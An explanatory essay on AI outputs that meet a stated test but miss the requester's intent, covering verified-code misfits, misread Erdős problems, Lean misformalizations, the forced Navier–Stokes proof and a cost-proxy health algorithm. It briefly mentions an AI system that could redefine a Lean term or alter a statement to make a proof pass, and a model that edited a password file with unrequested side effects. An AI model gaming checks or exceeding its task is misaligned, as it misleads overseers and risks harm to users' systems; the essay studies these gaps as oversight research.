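# Correct answers to the wrong question in delegating work to superhuman AI

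## What is the difference between a correct answer and a useful one?

People who delegate work to an AI system usually check the result against a test written beforehand, but a result can pass the test and still be useless to them. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sorting. A programmer who wants a program that sorts lists writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must guarantee. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A verifier, which is software that proves that code meets its specification on every possible input, passes a program that sorts correctly. It also passes a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no items out of order. The programmer never specified that the output must contain the same items as the input.

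The *stated criterion* is the test someone uses to check an output. Here it is the specification, but in other cases it may be a theorem statement, a suite of software tests, a metric or the literal wording of a request. The requester's *intent* is what they meant by the request, including whatever they took for granted, such as that the items would survive. Their *purpose* is what they wanted the output for. Intent and purpose can differ because people sometimes ask for the wrong thing. For example, someone who wants to find duplicate accounts may ask for a customer list sorted by surname. They may get exactly the list they had in mind and miss every duplicate in which the surname is spelled differently.

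An output is *correct* if it meets the stated criterion. It *fits* if it serves the intent and purpose behind the request. A *misfit*, such as the empty list, is an output that is correct but does not fit.

### Why a pass rate leaves fit open

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes correct and useful outputs as sets. S is the set of outputs that meet the stated criterion, and U is the set of outputs that serve the purpose. (The paper defines U by the user's intent alone, but the argument also holds for purpose.) U normally has many members, since many programs do the same job and some do harmless extra work. A user who wants a copy of a code repository will not mind if the program first tries to install a tool that the machine already has. For a good request, Councilman and colleagues expect S to contain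 all of U and other outputs too, because the user leaves some of what they want unstated. Misfits are the outputs in S but not in U.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three systems have each produced 1,000 outputs, 99% of which meet the stated criterion, and that no output that fails the criterion serves the purpose.

| | In S and in U | In S, not in U | Outside S | Share in S | Share in U |
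|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 980 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 98% |
| System B | 500 | 490 | 10 | 99% | 50% |
| System C | 0 | 990 | 10 | 99% | 0% |

If S contains all of U, the probability that an output serves its purpose is the probability that it meets the criterion multiplied by the probability that an output which meets the criterion also serves the purpose: P(U) = P(S) × P(U | S). Testing against the criterion measures only the first factor. The second is 0.99 for System A and zero for System C. A 99% pass rate therefore means that at most 99% of outputs are useful, and possibly none are. But a criterion can also reject outputs that would have served the purpose, and then the useful share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

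*Reliability evidence* is a record of how often people or programs scored a system's past outputs as good. How useful it is here depends on how they did the scoring. Amster and colleagues assembled a test set that contains an extreme case. It has 362 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal specification in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs. In 182 of the pairs the two disagree, and all 182 pass the verifier. The people who built the underlying collection chose those pairs to pass it, so the number is no guide to how common such mismatches are in ordinary work. But the test set does show that a verifier's approval can carry no information about whether a specification matches its requirement.

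### Three kinds of misfit

Statisticians named this problem long before people could delegate work to AI. Hypothesis testing has two standard kinds of error, the false alarm and the missed effect. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Its cases, most of them from Kimball's own experience at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cover the three forms that a mismatch between answer and problem can take.

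An output may answer *a different question* from the one the requester meant. An engineer brought a statistician nineteen particle sizes, said that the method could not detect anything below 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the distribution. The statistician gave the engineer a paper on truncated normal distributions, which is the right reference for that question. But the nineteen numbers were cut-off diameters, not particle measurements, and were fixed by how long the engineer had let the material settle in a liquid. The real data were the percentages of particles larger than each cut-off, which required a different method.

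Councilman and colleagues found the same problem in AI-written code for Ansible, a language for administering remote computers. They asked six language models for code to copy a file from one path to another, and they meant that the file should be duplicated on the remote machine. All six wrote code that copied the file from the controlling machine to the remote one, possibly because Ansible's copy command does this by default. This was a single ambiguous request, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. When the criterion is a formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant, the fault is called a *misformalization*, and AI systems have proved theorems with this fault.

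An output may also concern *the wrong quantity*. A geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by neutrons with those caused by gamma rays, using the slopes of mutation frequency against dose. The neutron beam contained about 7% gamma radiation, so the geneticist reduced the neutron doses by 7% and had a statistician test the difference between the slopes. But the mutation counts still included the mutations caused by the gamma rays in the beam. In Kimball's repaired model, a raw dose *w* produces 0.07*gw* + 0.93*nw* mutations plus a constant, where *g* and *n* are the effects of gamma rays and neutrons per unit of dose. Plotted against the reduced dose of 0.93*w*, the slope is *n* + 0.075*g*. The geneticist wanted *n*, so this slope was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error of 0.075*g*.

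The remaining kind is *an omitted consideration*, where the request leaves out something that matters. Another geneticist asked for a test of whether two genetic markers in a virus occur independently, and mentioned in passing that a second experiment, about twice as large, was probably of little use because it counted only some of the offspring. The statistician ignored the remark and correctly tested the first experiment, but the result was inconclusive. He found a way to combine the two experiments, which settled the question, only after the geneticist came back and pressed the point. Kimball concedes that such an answer is often the right answer to the right problem, just not the best one, so there is no sharp line between an omission and an ordinary mediocre answer.

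Correct answers can also do harm. In the Ansible study, one model was asked to lock a user's password and directly edited the file where Linux keeps its hashed passwords. The solution worked, but it also changed when the user would have to reset the password, which nobody had requested. A mistake in that file could have had serious consequences for the whole system.

These kinds overlap. One could say that the empty list answers a different question ("is this in order?") or that the programmer omitted a condition. The distinction still helps in looking for problems. Comparing the criterion with the request may reveal a different question, but noticing a wrong quantity requires knowing what the number is for, and noticing an omission may require knowledge that isn't in the request. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave an opinion, without a count, on which kind is most common in large projects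 at the contractor TRW. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) wrote that requirements often suffer from simple omissions and errors, but more often from ambiguities that look definitive and are discovered much later.

A misfit is neither an error nor a deception. An error lies outside S. In the Ansible study, for example, some models used the wrong package name when they tried to install software on Debian, a version of Linux. The installation failed, and a test for the software's presence would reveal that. But whether something counts as an error or a misfit depends on the criterion, which people can change. If they add the requirement that the output keep the input's items, the empty-list program becomes an error.

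To deceive, a system must create a false impression, for instance by faking a test result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, distinguish deception from accidental flaws, which include misunderstood requirements and badly specified ones, such as those that omit necessary context. They call these accidental flaws long-standing risks of human research. A deceptive system could exploit the gap between S and U on purpose, but the gap can also exist without bad faith, as in the empty-list program, which involves no deception.

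### Verification, validation and the vague question

John Tukey's *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) gives a reason to doubt that better criteria can fully close the gap. Tukey preferred "an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague", to an exact answer to the wrong one, because an analyst's knowledge of what the problem really is will be approximate at best. If so, S can only approximate U. The statistician George Box made a related distinction, as the magazine *Significance* explains, between the "big approximation", which turns the real question into a formal one, and the "small approximation", which solves the formal one. Work on correctness improves the small approximation.

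The statistician David Hand has never been entirely convinced by either saying and thinks they sound like soundbites. His complaint has some merit, because an answer to the right question can also be useless if it is too loose for anyone to act on. The sayings are better taken as a warning about where the unexamined mistake tends to be than as a ranking of the two approximations.

Engineers turned the same idea into two separate procedures. Verification checks whether a team is building the product right, and validation checks whether it is building the right product. Amster and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1984 paper by Boehm. But that paper, as reproduced in UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), defines validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements. By that definition, a product that complies with bad requirements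 passes both checks.

Boehm's earlier writing is closer to the slogan. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) argues that engineers who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program have not met their full responsibility, because they must also make sure that the specification is appropriate and the result useful. In one example, a team programmed an order-processing system beautifully from the top down but spent too little effort deciding what the top should be. The system proved more error-prone and frustrating than the clumsy manual one it replaced. Boehm also reports that requirements changed by 25% during the average project at one IBM software laboratory, so U may change while a team is still working towards S.

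NASA's handbook for systems engineers makes the same distinction as the slogan. Verifying a product means collecting evidence that it meets every "shall" statement in the specification, while validating it means comparing it with what customers and users expect, in the environment where they will use it and with the actual users whenever possible. Under the heading "Pass Verification but Fail Validation?", the handbook warns that this sometimes happens, causing delay, redesign and occasionally the loss of the whole project. Its main remedies are to describe early on how people will operate the system and to talk with them often. Both remedies assume that these people can tell whether the system is what they needed once they see it working.

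### When the worker outstrips the overseer

Kimball's misfits were discovered largely by accident. The engineer with the particle sizes was working through the statistician's method on an old calculator and found that one result was far outside the range of a printed table. If the engineer had received a finished estimate instead of a method to apply by hand, probably no one would have noticed the odd number. In another case, a researcher at a seminar thanked a statistician for advice given by telephone, and as they talked they realized that the advice had been for a different situation. Kimball pointed out that people hear only about the errors of this kind that get corrected, and supposed that there must be many more. That is a reasonable guess, and it applies to any attempt to count misfits.

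People who delegate to AI increasingly receive finished work. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved. Shorter requests leave more of the person's intent unstated. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before experts become unable to understand it, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

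*Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may outperform them at a task. Much of it relies on some work being easier to check than to produce. Finding a proof can take years, while a computer may confirm it in minutes, and checking that a list is in order only requires comparing each item with the next. When checking is that much easier, a weak overseer can supervise a strong worker. Other tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), these put the most strain on human oversight.

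Researchers have proposed several ways to make checking easier. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a person judges the arguments instead of doing the task. Recursive reward modelling delegates parts of the judging to trained models but ultimately relies on human judgement. Process reward models score each reasoning step separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which surveys these methods, notes that the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where, unlike in much open-ended work, a step often has an answer that someone can verify immediately. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

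The usual statement of the problem also covers only part of it. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, describes systems whose capabilities may exceed their evaluators' ability to assess correctness. If correctness means meeting a fixed criterion, this is a problem about S, for which an excellent checker may exist. Councilman and colleagues stress that no program can directly test whether an output belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's mind, so only the user can decide. They describe this as a property of the problem, not a design choice in their tool. The tool can list the choices that code makes beyond the formal request so that the user can confirm them, but their evaluation on 21 tasks skipped that step and accepted any program that met the request.

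A stronger verifier would not help, because it could still only check answers against the criterion. As AI systems improve, automatic tests of S can keep pace, but judging U still requires a person with limited time. More capable systems may work out U for themselves, or other systems and specification-checking tools may help people judge it. Someone would still need grounds for believing that the judgement was right.

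One possible ground is evidence of reliability, since a system whose outputs have been good a thousand times has perhaps earned trust for the next one. The other is understanding, which comes in two forms. *Understanding the question* means knowing what would and would not serve the purpose, and why. *Understanding the answer* means following how an output works or why it is true. A person can have either without the other. A user may know what they want installed on a server without knowing which package provides it on Debian, while the statistician who tested the two slopes understood the regression but not the radiation. In the statistician's case, each party knew something the other didn't, and Kimball thought a single question about the "corrected" doses would have exposed the mistake.

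The central question is whether a record of correct outputs can show that outputs serve their purpose, or whether somebody must understand the question, the answer or both. In one of NASA's examples, a pilot performs flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up to check whether the controls are readable in low light. The pilot has to understand flying but not how the panel works. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, hold that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", and want the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain its design and behaviour to an auditor without AI help. The two cases differ in how soon someone would notice that an output does not serve its purpose. The pilot finds out within minutes whether the controls are readable, whereas a flaw in research code can pass into a trained model and, as Bodkin and colleagues warn, may not be detectable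 there.

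## How can a proved theorem miss the question that was meant?

In mathematics, a computer can settle completely whether an answer is correct, so any remaining mismatch with the intended question is easy to see. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules and a few standard axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof that has no gaps marked for later, the theorem is true as written. This guarantee covers the formal statement and every definition it uses, but not the English description that authors usually put above it, because the kernel ignores comments. It also ignores the theorem's name, so Lean would accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 under the name "Riemann hypothesis". As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points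 out, people must still make sure that the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

### Fifty correct answers to unintended problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects on a website. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on the Gemini Deep Think model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* how many answers passed each stage of checking.

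| Stage | Number | Share of graded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Responses that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 | |
| Responses that people could grade | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia and its verifier work in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean. Human mathematicians set aside 12 of the 212 responses as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. They found fundamental flaws in 137 of the others. The remaining 63 correctly answered the problem as Aletheia had read it, but 50 of them (79%) did not answer the problem Erdős had meant. Many of these 50 solutions were trivial.

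In the earlier notation, P(S) was 63/200 and P(U | S) was 13/63, or about 21%. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed responses but kept all 50 misfits.

Misfits are overrepresented among the solved problems, because a misreading often makes a problem easier and a system is more likely to solve easy problems. The 79% therefore doesn't measure how many Erdős problems have a faulty or ambiguous statement. The 50 misfits are only about 7% of the 700 problems attempted, though that figure leaves out any problem that Aletheia misread and failed to solve.

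Some of the 50 came from faulty questions, where the website or Erdős himself had omitted or miscopied something, making the problem too easy. More often the question was sound, but Aletheia gave a technical term a valid meaning other than the intended one. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions of whole numbers. To find its value at 12, one convention uses the pairs of numbers that add up to 12, and another uses the pairs that multiply to 12. Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, but the researchers had not given Aletheia that information. Much of the 79% is therefore due to missing information, and a system that had it would probably have done better, though it is unclear by how much.

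The experts spent longest on the last step, checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues found the literature search the harder of the two. Before this step they had counted substantially more than 13 meaningful solutions, and as many as nine that looked new. In the end five looked new. Three of these solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

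Several layers of checking did not reveal the flaw in Problem 75. Aletheia's solution was correct, the problem it solved was not trivial, and the website had copied the question accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned that Erdős's own wording was flawed only when it consulted outside experts.

### Where formal statements go wrong

Writing a question in Lean removes the ambiguity about what the system must prove, but the Lean statement may not match the question that was meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, maintained by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. The paper sorts these mismatches, called misformalizations, into three levels by how much of the fault lies in the original text.

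At the *translation* level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and the person or program that writes the Lean version gets it wrong.

At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement is accurate but leaves out details that its readers would supply. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* takes infinitely many values that are "(*k* − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. One is that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides every value of *f*. Without that condition, the answer could be trivially "no", because none of the values would be (*k* − 2)-power-free. Mathematicians often leave such conditions unstated, but a Lean statement has to include them.

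At the *source* level, the informal statement is itself not what its author intended, as with problem 75.

Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection. The two most common types, which account for 48% and 35% of the fixes, both belong to the translation level, so at least 83% of the faults arose even though the original text was clear. Aletheia's misfits had a different pattern because it worked from the informal text, with no translation to get wrong. The true share of source faults in the collection may well be higher than in this count, which includes only faults that somebody noticed. A Lean expert can repair a bad translation without knowing the field, but a fault in the source may be visible only to someone who knows what the author intended.

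Two problems that AI systems have solved show how the levels can combine. Erdős problem 124 is about which whole numbers can be written as sums of powers of given bases. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, to prove the Lean statement of the problem from Formal Conjectures. That statement turned out to contain an unintended extra hypothesis. Lean's kernel would have accepted a proof that relied on the hypothesis, even though such a proof would have established a weaker result than the one intended. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the error did no harm.

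According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős posed the informal problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made it a consequence of a known result. Lean could not detect this missing condition or the extra one in another version of problem 124.

In its earlier wording, Problem 728 was to determine whether there are infinitely many *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* had to be at least some small fixed fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* had to exceed *n* by at least a constant times log *n*. Choosing *a* = *n* gives a one-line answer. Both expressions then equal *n*!*b*!, so one divides the other, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *b*, which is far more than log *n* when *n* is large.

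Readers of Bloom's site concluded that the question must have been meant to exclude such cases. The version that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved in January 2026 keeps *a* and *b* well below *n* and requires the excess to lie between two multiples of log *n*. This version needed a real argument, but Kevin Barreto, who worked on the result and co-wrote Feng and colleagues' paper, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human work. Lean would have accepted a proof of either version. It is also hard to tell whether the missing upper limit on *a* and *b* was an underspecified detail or a source error, because that depends on what the people who posed the question in the 1970s had in mind.

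Proof attempts are now one way to find these faults. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations, so a surprisingly easy proof of an open conjecture is a reason to reread the statement.

### Fixing the statement in advance

A system that writes Lean proofs could also alter the statement, by mistake or to cheat. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that guards against this. It contains 68 conjectures from Bloom's site, and a system must prove or disprove each in Lean. A program called Comparator checks each submission against a trusted copy of the statement. The statement and every definition behind it must be identical, and the proof must assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without the check on definitions,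 a system could keep the theorem's wording but redefine one of its terms to make the theorem trivial. Comparator also rechecks the whole proof outside the environment where the AI worked.

Adamczewski and Bloom write that this leaves only the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox to trust. But these can only guarantee that an accepted proof proves the trusted statement. Whether that statement is the question Erdős asked still depends largely on Bloom's reading. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures, and when it had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. The other 18 were written by software, and Bloom reviewed each one. When a problem was not well posed, he chose the candidate that seemed to capture its "spirit", which was usually the hardest one.

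In an earlier experiment, an AI agent tried all 353 statements about Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. Part of problem 741 used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density stayed open. Whether the agent confirmed Erdős's guess therefore depends on which kind of density the reader chooses.

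A strict criterion can also exclude useful work. Mathematicians often treat a proof that a conjecture implies some famous unsolved problem as the definitive word on that conjecture, but the benchmark gives no credit for this because it neither proves nor disproves the conjecture. Under these rules, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Nobody seems to have disputed that the two solutions address the right questions, perhaps because the person who chose the statements also runs the site where mathematicians argue about what the problems mean.

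### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In the Erdős cases someone had stated the question badly or read it differently from its author. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations concerns a careful official text that OpenAI's system satisfied exactly. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − νΔ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* an external force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Under the official problem statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, a solver can prove any one of four alternatives.

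| Alternative | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating box | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Allowed, if smooth | Some smooth start and force lead to breakdown |
| D | Repeating box | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

A and C could both be true, because A concerns only fluids without an external force, while a proof of C may use one. A proof of C with a force would win the prize but leave open what an unforced fluid does.

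On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, which used a force. A group of about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. For the Lean version, OpenAI used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation. People had therefore fixed the formal question before anyone had this answer, so nobody could accuse OpenAI of tailoring the question to the proof.

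Any flow satisfies the first equation if one may choose the force afterwards. One can pick a velocity and a pressure, compute the left-hand side and call the result *f*. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* uses this approach. This is difficult because Fefferman's text requires a smooth force, so *f* and all its derivatives must stay finite even at the moment the speed becomes infinite.

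OpenAI's flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. If τ is the time left until blowup, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The greatest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − *h*). The core's volume therefore shrinks like τ^(3/2 − *h*). Its kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it shrinks like τ^(1/2 − 3*h*). As τ approaches zero, the greatest speeds become infinite while the core's energy falls to zero.

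In a ring around the core, this vortex alone would need an infinite force to sustain it. The construction therefore adds rapidly varying pulses to the ring. An exponentially small push starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the vortex. The pulses carry momentum in a pattern that cancels the infinite part of the required force, and further corrections make the remaining force smooth. OpenAI stresses that the fluid's own motion, not an imposed infinite force, produces the breakdown.

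Many experts nevertheless thought this was the wrong problem. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* in *Scientific American* quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that the Clay problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. Fefferman gave a similar reason for preferring fluids without walls, telling *Quanta Magazine* that without a boundary "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

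Diego Córdoba, who developed the strategy behind the forced proofs with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that including a force makes complete sense because every fluid we know of is under some external force. This is a good reason to study forced fluids in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's force resembles any that act on real fluids. Martínez-Zoroa conceded that most other groups were working on the problem without a force.

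About nine days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) made the objection more precise in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. They proved that a flow with two features of OpenAI's solution cannot blow up if the force is switched off beforehand. The features are a core with perfect symmetry around its axis and a set of limits on how fast the flow, averaged around that axis, grows. This rules out using the force only to set such a flow moving and then letting it blow up without help, which would have given an unforced blowup from a smooth start.

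Their proof concerns forces that are *analytic*, including zero force. A force is analytic if, near each point, a power series gives its exact values. If the force is analytic, so is the velocity at each moment before the blowup, and an analytic velocity with perfect symmetry in the core must have the same symmetry throughout the surrounding region. Constantin and colleagues then show that a fully symmetric flow within the growth limits never blows up, as long as the force and its first two derivatives stay bounded. This result does not apply to OpenAI's force, which is smooth but not analytic.

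Uniform gravity is constant and therefore analytic, so it could not replace OpenAI's force. This further weakens Córdoba's defence as applied to this proof. But Howlett's summary, that the method can never work without a very contrived force, slightly overstates the theorem, which might not apply to a related construction without a perfectly symmetric core.

*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) seems to answer the charge that the force is contrived. It shows that, for a fluid starting from rest, forces that cause blowup lie arbitrarily close, by a certain measure of distance, to every smooth force whose flow stays smooth. The proof clears a small region of the existing flow and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup. Shrinking the copy by a factor λ turns its force into λ³*f*(λ*x*, λ²*t*). The measure adds up the size of the force over time, and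 a setting *s* controls how heavily it counts fine spatial detail. By this measure, the size of the shrunken force changes roughly like λ^(*s* − 1/2), so it can be made arbitrarily small only if *s* is below 1/2.

Every nearby force contains a miniature of the same contrived one, so the result doesn't make the force look any more natural. Such forces also aren't necessarily common just because they are close to everything. Every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction.

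### Who found the loophole?

Howlett writes that the language model, in a sense, "found and exploited a loophole" in the question. OpenAI's account doesn't support this description. OpenAI suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents that proved C had been told to work on it. The official text had allowed a force since 2000, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been pursuing that option for years. By 2023 they had used a less well-behaved force to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

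A weaker version of the charge holds up better. C allows a force but doesn't require one, so the agents could have looked for a blowup with *f* = 0, which would have proved C and refuted A. Their solution used a force instead. But a person trying to prove C would probably have done the same, and calling this a loophole assumes that C was never meant to count.

Fefferman, who wrote C, did not treat it as an oversight, and told Quanta Magazine of being "thrilled that the problem was solved". That reaction suggests the proof fits what Fefferman intended. It does not serve the experts who hoped to learn what a fluid does by itself. OpenAI, which does not intend to claim the prize, wanted to report on the progress of its models, and any solution of a famous open problem would have served that purpose. The same correct proof can therefore suit some of the people who wanted it and not others.

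OpenAI announced the result as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The announcement mentions the force, but the abstract of the proof does not. A mathematician could infer the force from the words "starts from rest", because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, but other readers might easily have missed it.

### The unforced proof

The question the experts cared about was answered separately within eleven weeks. On 20 November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up with no external force. The proof covers both unbounded space and the repeating box, so it refutes A and B.

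The proof follows what Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls one of the expected paths. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous error analysis then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) classes this as a Type I blowup, in which the speed grows no faster than a constant times τ^(−1/2). The speed of OpenAI's vortex grows slightly faster, which makes it Type II. The proof does not conflict with the theorem of Constantin and colleagues, which rules out unforced blowup only in flows that have both of the features it assumes.

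The released Lean code for the unforced proof, about 600,000 lines long, proves that blowup follows if a particular numerical profile exists. The file certifying that profile was still unavailable when Faisal (2026) described the release on 21 November in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. Buckmaster and Alpöge had published only a cryptographic hash of the file, which will let others confirm later that it is unchanged, and said the file would follow soon. A reader who knows only that the theorem "has a Lean proof" could miss that the proof depends on the profile, just as readers of a faulty formal statement can miss an extra hypothesis. Tao calls the work a proof and its general strategy broadly clear, but adds that it still needs a proper, professionally written version.

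### When a yes or no is not enough

A proof can also answer exactly the intended question and still disappoint, because mathematicians seldom want only a yes or no. Quanta Magazine notes that blowup in these equations has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules. Mathematicians care about blowup because of what it reveals about the equations, and a yes or no alone reveals little. Adamczewski and Bloom raise the same concern about their own benchmark. They say the effect of its solutions on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the ideas in them, and that this work "has only begun".

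One of those solutions shows how little a verdict may convey. Erdős problem 74 is about infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In the graphs concerned, one can take any finite piece with *n* points, delete at most *f*(*n*) lines, and then split the points into two groups with no line inside either group. The function *f* grows without limit but may do so very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly *f* grows, such a graph could still need infinitely many colours if no line may join two points of the same colour. GPT-6 Astra disproved this, and the Lean theorem establishes that for some *f* three colours are always enough. The argument itself appears to work for an *f* that grows roughly like log *n* / log log *n*, which is much more informative to a mathematician. The benchmark didn't require a growth rate, so it isn't in the theorem that Lean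 checked, and Bloom had to read the proof to find it.

The complaint is less convincing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came with a paper of more than 160 pages. Within about two weeks, Constantin and colleagues had used the properties described in the paper to work out what the force was doing, and by November other researchers had a simpler proof of forced blowup. They could not have done this with only a yes or no. But Constantin and colleagues did not check the proof themselves, so learning from a result does not always require following all of it.

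The Riemann hypothesis is a useful contrast, because mathematicians agree on what it means, and its statement has no list of alternatives and no optional force. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum of 1/*n*^*s* over all positive whole numbers *n* when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and which has a standard extension to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero of this function has real part 1/2. The function also has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and a Lean statement that didn't exclude them would be false. But textbooks mention this exception, and the hypothesis fits on one line, so a specialist can compare it with the Lean version in minutes.

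Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions, and released the proof on the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. Authors differ on how large a family "generalized" covers, which leaves a little more to check, but every version includes the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. Tao ranks it as the least digested of the three results released that day and expects that digesting it will take some time, although early analysis suggests that it draws on the full power of modern number theory and geometry.

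How useful such a proof is depends on what people want it for. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading the Lean code. Those who wanted to know why the zeros lie where they do will have to wait until someone can explain the proof.

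## What happens when a system optimizes the wrong quantity well?

A mathematician can check whether a proof answers the right question by rereading the theorem. It is harder to notice that a system is predicting or maximizing the wrong quantity, because that quantity usually tracks the one people want, up to a point. The best-documented case predates today's AI systems. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software accurately predicted how much each patient would cost, but its stated goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs.

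### Cost in place of need

Hospitals ran programs that gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' later medical costs and with how ill they were, as measured by diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure.

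The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated how ill they were.

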